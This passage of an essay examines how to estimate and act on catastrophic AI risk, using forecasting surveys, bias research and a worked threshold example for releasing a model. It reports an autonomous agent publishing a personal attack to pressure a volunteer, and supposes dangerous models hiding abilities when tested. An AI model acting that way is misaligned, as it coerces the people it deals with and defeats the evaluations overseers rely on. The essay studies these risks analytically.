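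Nobody yet knows how common such misconduct is outside tests. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but Anthropic (2026) describes a different kind of case, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. The agent was trying to make him change his mind. Published cases can't establish a rate, because companies may report some incidents and not others. SiliconANGLE reports that, according to OpenAI, the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

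A made-up calculation shows how far this evidence might move someone. Suppose she thought there was a 30 percent chance that developers can't reliably control their models' temperament, and that incidents like these are five times as likely if they can't. The incidents should then raise her estimate of that chance to 68 percent. If she also puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent without this control and 0.1 percent with it, her overall estimate of that risk should roughly double, from about 0.7 percent to 1.4 percent. The unreliable feeling of alarm would have raised it by only about a tenth.

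## Which way judgments of AI risk have erred

If people have consistently underestimated the danger from AI, it would make sense to raise their estimates, just as a cook should add 50 grams to the reading of a kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too little. Unlike reporting a higher risk than one believes, this correction would make the estimates more accurate. But nobody can check whether people have underestimated the worst dangers, because no AI catastrophe has happened and most of the predictions cover decades. The available record covers smaller questions, mostly about what AI can do rather than what harm it causes.

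### The spread of estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 answered. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

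Another 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about the same outcomes resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this probability should have been no higher than the one for the broader question, but the median was 10 percent. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

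A year before that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe, the median was 2.1 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts.

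The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from May and June 2026, when panel members made separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

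Self-selected groups, and groups chosen for their views, are further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people the institute brought together because they disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey before the speakers began.

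| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
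| AI experts, 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Worried experts in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 40–60% |

The outcomes differ between rows, so comparisons are rough. A permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive, for example, would count as disempowerment but not as the death of a tenth of humanity. Even so, some of these people must be badly wrong, and no single correction could suit them all. Doubling every estimate would barely change the sceptics' figure but would bring the Harvard audience's close to 100%.

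### Forecasters expected slower progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes. Of the four AI questions, three concerned scores on standard tests, and the fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

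| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four results, then dividing the experts' product by the superforecasters', gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If they count as one result of average strength, the ratio is just under 3. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about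 equally accurate.

The forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

AI researchers have underestimated their own field too. Their combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, the mathematician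 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Even recent forecasts have been too slow. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

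People who worry about AI have been somewhat better at forecasting its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts from 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a software engineering test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. However, they were forecasting only one year ahead, while the tournament's forecasters were looking about three years ahead.

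### From progress to harm

None of these errors shows that anyone underestimated harm. A forecaster who misjudges how soon AI will prove theorems can still be right about how likely it is to kill people, because that likelihood also depends on safeguards, how people use AI and how well they respond when something goes wrong.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The survey of researchers also suggests that forecasts of AI progress and estimates of its risk are only loosely connected. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' combined forecast for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in both years.

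Few forecasts about danger can be checked yet. One that can is from the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed. The median forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But when OpenAI first applied the higher rating, in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help. The forecasters may have underestimated OpenAI's caution as well as the danger. The rating also measures what a model might help someone do, not whether anyone has been hurt.

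Crime figures may soon provide a better test. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Even a much larger total wouldn't show how much of the loss AI had caused.

### Alarms that look false in hindsight

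In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused OpenAI of hype from the start, and GPT-2 is much less capable than models that anyone can now download.

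This alarm is easier to judge than most because OpenAI eventually dropped the precaution. If the full model had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, serious misuse should have followed its release. But OpenAI had never claimed that serious misuse was likely, and it admitted that it wasn't sure its decision was right. Holding back a research model for nine months does little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. Part of the worry also came true later, when criminals used newer models for fraud and impersonation.

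Warnings about the 2024 elections are a clearer case of exaggeration. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt the voting. In December, Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers don't catch everything, but nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a national election that year.

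Experts have also sometimes overestimated progress. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training radiologists a decade later.

Most alarms are harder to score than these. If someone takes a precaution and no harm follows, there may have been no danger, or the precaution may have worked. If the precaution was certain to work, there would have been no harm whether or not the danger was real, so the absence of harm is no evidence about the danger.

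Even when nobody takes a precaution, one warning that comes to nothing is weak evidence that the risk was overstated. Suppose one analyst thinks that 10 percent of a certain kind of warning come true, and another thinks that 1 percent do. The first gives a 90 percent probability that nothing will follow a given warning and the second gives 99 percent, so when nothing does, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in favour of the second. It rises to 6.7 after 20 independent warnings that come to nothing, and to more than 100 after 50. To apply this to AI, critics would need a full list of past warnings, with the probability that each speaker had in mind, rather than a handful of embarrassing examples picked afterwards.

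### Why people might be too calm

Since outcomes can't yet show which way people err, both sides also appeal to psychology. One well-known tendency is unrealistic optimism, where people often think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. Some error management theorists explain this as another evolved bias toward the less harmful mistake. They argue that trying and failing often does little harm, so overconfidence is beneficial. If they were right, optimism should disappear where failure would be ruinous, so there would be little reason to expect it about an AI catastrophe.

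Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, finds no good evidence of that pattern. Most experiments record only what people expect, and the same expectation can go with different behaviour. Someone who thinks a mugging is unlikely may be avoiding dangerous streets, or she may be taking no care at all. Where researchers have looked at precautions, optimism has sometimes discouraged them. During a flu outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic people were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. People are also more optimistic when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike them, and less so when they expect to have to justify their predictions. Neither influence depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Jefferson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, and mentions a study in which optimism had a good effect on the health behaviour of HIV-positive men.

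If she is right, optimism may not fade as the stakes rise. But this kind of optimism is often a belief that one will fare better than other people, which does not easily apply to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Jefferson also cites evidence that people are less prone to this bias about events they think they can't control, and most of the public probably sees AI that way. The bias should be strongest among developers, who have some control and can tell themselves that their own model is safer than a rival's.

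Developers also have a stake in continuing their projects. People often put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In experiments that Mark Keil and colleagues ran in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore and published in 2000, participants were more willing to continue a troubled software project when more of its budget had already been spent. A team that has spent a year on a model and then finds it hard to control could likewise keep patching it when it should start again. But nobody has measured how much this lowers developers' estimates of danger.

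People may also stay calm because they don't want to look frightened. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98 percent of groups.

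Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without embarrassment, and that it is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He wrote that no event will make it as socially acceptable to act on the danger from AI, so people shouldn't wait for one.

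Grace (2021), who also led the survey of researchers, doubts that fire alarms work like this. In a filmed rerun of the experiment that added an alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. She thinks groups usually accept a danger gradually, as evidence builds and a few people risk looking foolish. But she agrees that embarrassment slows this process and recommends that people adjust for it.

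Worry about AI has become much more respectable since then. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An anonymous survey gives researchers little reason to hide their fears. But anonymity can't remove the effect completely, because many of the students who stayed in the smoky room had persuaded themselves that the smoke was steam or something else harmless.

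### Why people might be too alarmed

Bad news attracts more attention than good news. Claire Robertson and colleagues showed this in 2023 with data from Upworthy, a website that had tested many versions of its headlines on readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by about 2 percent. Some stories about AI have become more frightening as they spread. In 2017, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing their own language. Facebook's researchers had only changed how they trained the bots, so that the bots would negotiate with people in English.

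The public gave the lowest estimates of danger on the institute's 2026 panel, although its estimates should have been especially high if frightening stories were inflating them. Asked about the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median member of the public said 35 percent, the median expert 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Yet the public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In the panel's previous survey, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. The news may be affecting how people feel about AI more than the probabilities they give.

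Self-selection better explains some of the highest estimates. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, so a high average among specialists could reflect who joined the field as well as what they learned there.

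The survey of researchers is less open to this objection, because it invited everyone with a recent paper at the chosen venues. Only 15 percent took part, but Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and found no sign that the low response rate had greatly affected the results. They also found that researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the experts it surveyed knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Neither survey can show whether studying the risks makes people worry or whether people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

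Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the people who do build it are likely to be less worried than equally informed people who stayed away. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

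### How large a correction

The best-supported correction is for people who expected slow progress, and the institute's panel gives a rough idea of its size. The experts' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both estimates and used to give rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Her overall estimate should have been 3.6 percent. If the advances of the past few years raise her probability of rapid progress to 60 percent, her estimate should rise to 6.8 percent, a little less than double. Expecting faster progress can't by itself raise it above 10 percent. The calculation ignores intermediate speeds and treats the panel's medians as one person's opinion, but it shows that even a large error about progress may justify only a modest change.

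Somebody who was already confident of rapid progress has almost nothing to correct. The same is true of a sceptic who expects rapid progress but thinks people will keep AI under control. The sceptic's estimate depends on evidence about control, such as the misconduct that AISI and OpenAI reported in 2026. The fact that other people underestimated test scores gives the Harvard audience no reason to go above 50 percent. If some of them got that figure mainly from like-minded friends, they should give it less weight, because those friends aren't independent sources.

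The case for expecting too much optimism is strongest when developers judge the risk of their own models, but nobody knows how large the error is. A company that multiplied its estimate by two or five to correct for this would be guessing. It would do better to get an estimate from outside testers who haven't seen its own, then have its staff defend their figure to those testers, because people tend to be less optimistic when they know they will have to justify a prediction.

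## How a decision-maker can set the threshold

An estimate that outside testers have challenged still doesn't tell a company what to do. The company has to compare it with the threshold for each precaution it could take. It can do this in seven steps:

1. Name the decision and who bears each cost.
2. List the available precautions from cheapest to most expensive.
3. Estimate what each precaution costs, how much harm the danger would do, and what fraction of that harm the precaution would avert.
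4. Calculate a threshold for each precaution, assuming that any cheaper ones worth taking are already in place.
5. Compare the thresholds with an honest credence and its range.
6. Ask whether another test could change the choice.
7. Write down in advance what would tighten or relax each precaution.

We can return to the company whose new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, this time with a fuller set of made-up figures.

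### From costs to thresholds

The company has to decide whether to release the model next month through its own website, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. The question "Is the model safe?" is too general to specify that decision. Publishing the weights would be a different decision, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

The company can take one of two precautions. It can spend $1 million on safeguards, mainly software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Or it can delay the release for six months while engineers retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge. The delay would cost the company $10 million in revenue and its customers $20 million, for a total of $30 million.

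If the model has the dangerous capability and the company does nothing, there is a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is therefore $200 million. This figure already accounts for the likely case that nobody attacks, so the credence should be only the probability that the model has the capability. The safeguards would avert 80 percent of the loss, and the delay 90 percent.

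Each threshold is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert. The safeguards would avert $160 million, so their threshold is 1/160, or 0.6 percent. The delay would avert $180 million, so its threshold is 30/180, or 17 percent.

But if the company adds the safeguards, only $40 million of the loss remains. The delay can avert 90 percent of that, or $36 million, so its threshold rises to 30/36, or 83 percent. This assumes the delay works as well against attackers who can get past the safeguards as against anyone else. If it stopped all the attackers who got past the safeguards, its threshold would still be 75 percent.

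Considering the cheap precaution first can prevent unnecessary spending. At a credence of 33 percent, a company that considered the delay first would find it worthwhile, since the threshold for delay is 17 percent. It would then find safeguards worth adding too, and pay for both when the safeguards alone would have been enough.

### Comparing the thresholds with the evidence

Before testing, the company puts the chance that the model has the capability at 10 percent. Its test flags 90 percent of models that have the capability and 20 percent of models that don't. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the capability, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 without it. A positive result raises the probability that the model has the capability to 90/270, or 33 percent. A negative result lowers it to 10/730, or 1.4 percent.

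The table gives the expected total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including both the precautions and the harm they don't prevent.

| Choice | After a negative test (1.4%) | Before testing (10%) | After a positive test (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no precautions | 2.7 | 20 | 66.7 |
| Add safeguards | 1.5 | 5 | 14.3 |
| Delay | 30.3 | 32 | 36.7 |
| Add safeguards and delay | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.3 |

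Adding safeguards and releasing on schedule is the best choice in every column. If the company raised its credence from 33 percent to 85 percent to be safe, it would also delay the release, and its expected costs would rise by $18 million.

The testers may disagree about the starting figure. Suppose one puts it at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. After a positive result, their credences would be 8 percent and 66 percent, so both would want the safeguards but not the delay. They would disagree about the safeguards only after a negative result, which would leave the first tester at 0.25 percent and the second at 5 percent. The company can add the safeguards without settling the argument, because doing so wastes about $600,000 if the first tester is right, while leaving them out carries an expected loss of about $7 million if the second is right.

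The decision about the delay is more sensitive to how well the safeguards work. After a positive result, the delay becomes worth adding if the safeguards avert less than half of the loss. A company could easily be too confident in its safeguards. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. If a fault switched off the example's safeguards half of the time, they would avert only 40 percent of the loss. The threshold for adding the delay would fall to 28 percent, and a positive test would justify the delay. The company should therefore spend some of its testing budget on attacking its own safeguards.

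### Whether another test is worth running

A cheap and effective precaution can make it less important to know whether the danger is real. With these figures, the company would add the safeguards and skip the delay whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing for this decision. If the safeguards didn't exist, the same test would be worth $8.1 million, because a positive result would lead the company to delay instead of releasing.

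A single positive result would justify adding the delay only if it were at least 45 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. With the company's test, it is only 4.5 times as likely. If a second, independent test of the same quality were also positive, the credence would rise to 69 percent, which is still too low to justify the delay.

A second test could change the decision about safeguards if the first was negative. Two negative results would lower the credence to 0.17 percent, below the threshold of 0.6 percent. The second test would be worth about $570,000, allowing for the chance that it would be positive, so the company should run it only if it costs less than that.

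Two tests are independent only if they don't fail for the same reason. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) proves that when a detector shares a blind spot with the system it guards and can't tell a harmless case from a fatal one, it must let both through equally often. Changing the detector's threshold can't stop more of these fatal cases without also stopping more of the harmless ones.

Suppose a third of dangerous models hide their ability when they recognise a test, and so look exactly like harmless models. The company's test would flag only 20 percent of these, so its overall hit rate would fall to 67 percent, and a negative result would leave the credence at 4.4 percent. Repeating the test would help very little, because even a hundred negative results would rule out only the dangerous models that don't hide, leaving the credence at about 3.6 percent. To lower it further, the company would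 need a different kind of test, such as one that examines the model's internal workings or retrains it to bring out hidden abilities.

Qian also argues that a threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes rise. If new intelligence in the example raised the chance of an attack from 2 percent to 20 percent, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and the threshold for adding the delay would fall from 83 percent to 8.3 percent. The company should then delay unless the test is negative, and the test, which was worth nothing before, would be worth about $18 million.

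### Writing down the rules in advance

A company that chooses a threshold after seeing the result can pick one that permits what it already wanted to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes this one of its main arguments for setting limits on risk beforehand. The company in the example could commit to the following rules before it runs the test.

| What the company learns | What it does |
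|---|---|
| The test is positive, and outside testers find that the safeguards avert less than half of the loss | Adds the delay |
| The expected loss rises to $2 billion | Adds the delay unless the test is negative |
| The test is positive, and engineers find a way to achieve the same as the delay for under $12 million | Takes that option |
| Two independent tests are negative | Removes the safeguards |

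The threshold for removing a precaution can be lower than the threshold for adopting it, because the company can't recover what it has already spent. If building the safeguards cost $600,000 of the $1 million and running them costs the other $400,000, they are worth keeping at any credence above 0.25 percent. Two negative tests would bring the credence below even this lower threshold.

The rules also need a review date. Otherwise the company may never run the tests that would let it drop the safeguards, like De Lara's traveller, who keeps taking the detour because she no longer learns anything about the snakes.

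Overly detailed rules can have bad effects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes several examples in its list of past changes. The first version, in 2023, required testing every three months. Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones, so in 2024 it allowed six months between tests. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because a fixed test can miss a new danger or trigger a warning too soon.

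Anthropic relaxed one threshold in the same revision. It had planned to require stronger protections once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and operate on its own. It later concluded that these abilities didn't call for such protections at the level it had first considered, and decided that they should prompt further testing instead. The old rule would have triggered a false alarm. But an outsider can't easily tell a correction like this from a company excusing itself from an inconvenient promise. Publishing the losses and costs behind the threshold would have made this easier, because Anthropic would then have had to say which figures had changed.

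### When other people bear the loss

So far, the company has counted harm to anyone as if it were its own. In practice, a company might bear only a small part of the harm from an attack, because victims may be unable to prove it was responsible and it can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose it bears 1 percent of the loss, or $2 million, but the whole cost of the safeguards. The safeguards would then save the company at most $1.6 million, and its threshold for adding them would rise from 0.6 percent to 62.5 percent.

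At a credence of 33 percent, this company would release the model without safeguards. It would save $1 million and add about $53 million to the expected harm, nearly all of it to other people. Its estimate of the danger could already be accurate, so better tests alone wouldn't solve the problem. Making its managers more pessimistic wouldn't solve it either, unless they became far more pessimistic than the evidence supports.

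Making the company liable for more of the harm would help, but the share it must bear to make safeguards worth adding for the company depends on the evidence. That share is 2 percent after a positive test, a little over 6 percent before testing, and 46 percent after a negative test. A company that expects to pay a tenth of the damages would therefore add safeguards before testing or after a positive test, but skip them after a negative test, even though they would still be worth adding for society.

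Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Some heads of AI companies also want outside rules. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

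Regulators can have the opposite bias. The public may blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a useful product that arrives late. If a regulator counted only a tenth of the cost of the delay, its threshold for adding the delay to the safeguards would fall from 83 percent to 8.3 percent. It would order the delay even before the test, and people would lose $30 million to avert $3.6 million of expected harm. Whoever sets the threshold should count the costs to everyone, including customers who would have to wait.

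Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society. In the example, the company is therefore better placed to estimate the 10 percent, and the government the 2 percent chance of an attack.

A threshold set by an outsider also gives the company a reason to report a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also ask different people to assess each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust her estimate to reach a chosen total. But if all the assessors err in the same direction, their errors will compound.

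Price worries about what happens after the experts have given their estimate. He writes that hospital managers shouldn't be able to override consultants on critical care, however annoying they find the consultants. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must promptly share the assessment with the board, along with the internal criticism it received. They can still overrule the experts, but this requirement makes it harder to ignore them quietly.

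### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Regulators in other industries often set a fixed limit on risk instead of calculating a threshold for each precaution. Koessler and colleagues give several examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's added risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability differs by a factor of up to 100,000 between industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have worked them out by comparing costs and benefits.

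A fixed limit is easy to state and treats similar dangers alike, but it can require precautions that cost more than they save. Suppose a regulator allows each model to cause at most $5 million of expected harm. After a positive test, the model in the example would have an expected harm of $13.3 million even with safeguards, so the company would have to delay, at a cost of $30 million, to avert $12 million of harm.

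This limit would also reward the company for not testing. At the original 10 percent credence, the expected harm with safeguards is only $4 million, so the company could release the model without testing it. A regulator that sets a fixed limit therefore also needs to require tests.

Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The delay in the example costs 2.5 times as much as the harm it would avert after a positive test. If "grossly" means more than three times, the company has to delay. This rule deliberately favours false alarms, since it in effect counts every dollar of harm three times. That may be fair when the people at risk gain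 nothing from the model. But if the $200 million already includes extra weight for their losses, the rule weights those losses twice.

The Dutch nuclear industry's limits require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. The regulator therefore treats 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser would disagree, but by publishing the limits, the regulator at least makes that judgment public.

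Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision by themselves. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra protections, and rely mainly on those thresholds. It is easier to test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon than to estimate how many people will die. But a capability is only one part of a risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make the thresholds too strict.

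A decision-maker should use the amount of computation used to train a model only to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act does this by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. This test produces many false alarms, which is acceptable when a false alarm leads only to evaluations, reports and security work, but the test is far too crude to justify banning a model.

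### What companies and regulators do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions before they were sure they needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model required them. These protections include classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Two months later, as a precaution, OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological and chemical danger, which requires stronger safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

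Both companies still use these policies, although Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version took effect in July. In the European Union, a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rule or decision | Which error it favours | Are costs stated? | How a precaution can end |
|---|---|---|---|
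| ASL-3 protections, 2025 (Anthropic) | False alarms | In words only: "moderate" extra computing and some blocked legitimate requests | Anthropic may remove or adjust them if it finds the model is below the threshold |
| Precautionary "High" rating, 2025 (OpenAI) | False alarms | No figures | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones |
| Current policy, 2026 (Anthropic) | False alarms for existing safeguards; more willing to risk a miss when only a delay would help and rivals are close | Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks, but needn't give figures | Anthropic reports important changes; a promised delay can end if it loses its lead |
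| EU Code of Practice | False alarms, through a required safety margin | No figures | The company revises its framework, explains why and informs the regulator |
| Proposal by Koessler and colleagues | False alarms, especially for severe and irreversible harm | Costs should influence the limit or what a company must do above it | A company may replace one measure with another if the risk stays within the limit |

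None of these rules specifies the credence at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Anthropic's 2025 decision comes closest to the first steps of the procedure, because the precaution was narrow and imposed a fairly light burden. The protections target long, detailed help with building weapons, not single facts that are already widely available, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. This limits the harm from false alarms, which makes a low threshold easier to defend.

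The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time let the company release a model without the stronger protections only if the model was far enough below the capability threshold, so the company had to use them whenever it couldn't rule out the danger. That standard is sensible for safeguards like those in the example, whose threshold is 0.6 percent, but it would be a poor one for the delay, whose threshold is 83 percent once the safeguards are in place.

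In 2026, OpenAI used the same phrase in a more serious case, when it announced that it could not rule out that a model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Earlier models had reached only "High". The "Critical" level calls for more demanding precautions, including protections while a model is still in development. Because "cannot rule out" could describe a credence of 2 percent or 60 percent, the announcement would be more useful to outsiders if it included a range of probabilities.

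Anthropic found another way to deal with a danger it could no longer confidently rule out. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Writing a report takes little effort, so Anthropic could do it without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

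### When a rival won't take the precaution

Both companies take competition into account. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It has said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

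Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It limits the promise because it thinks that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

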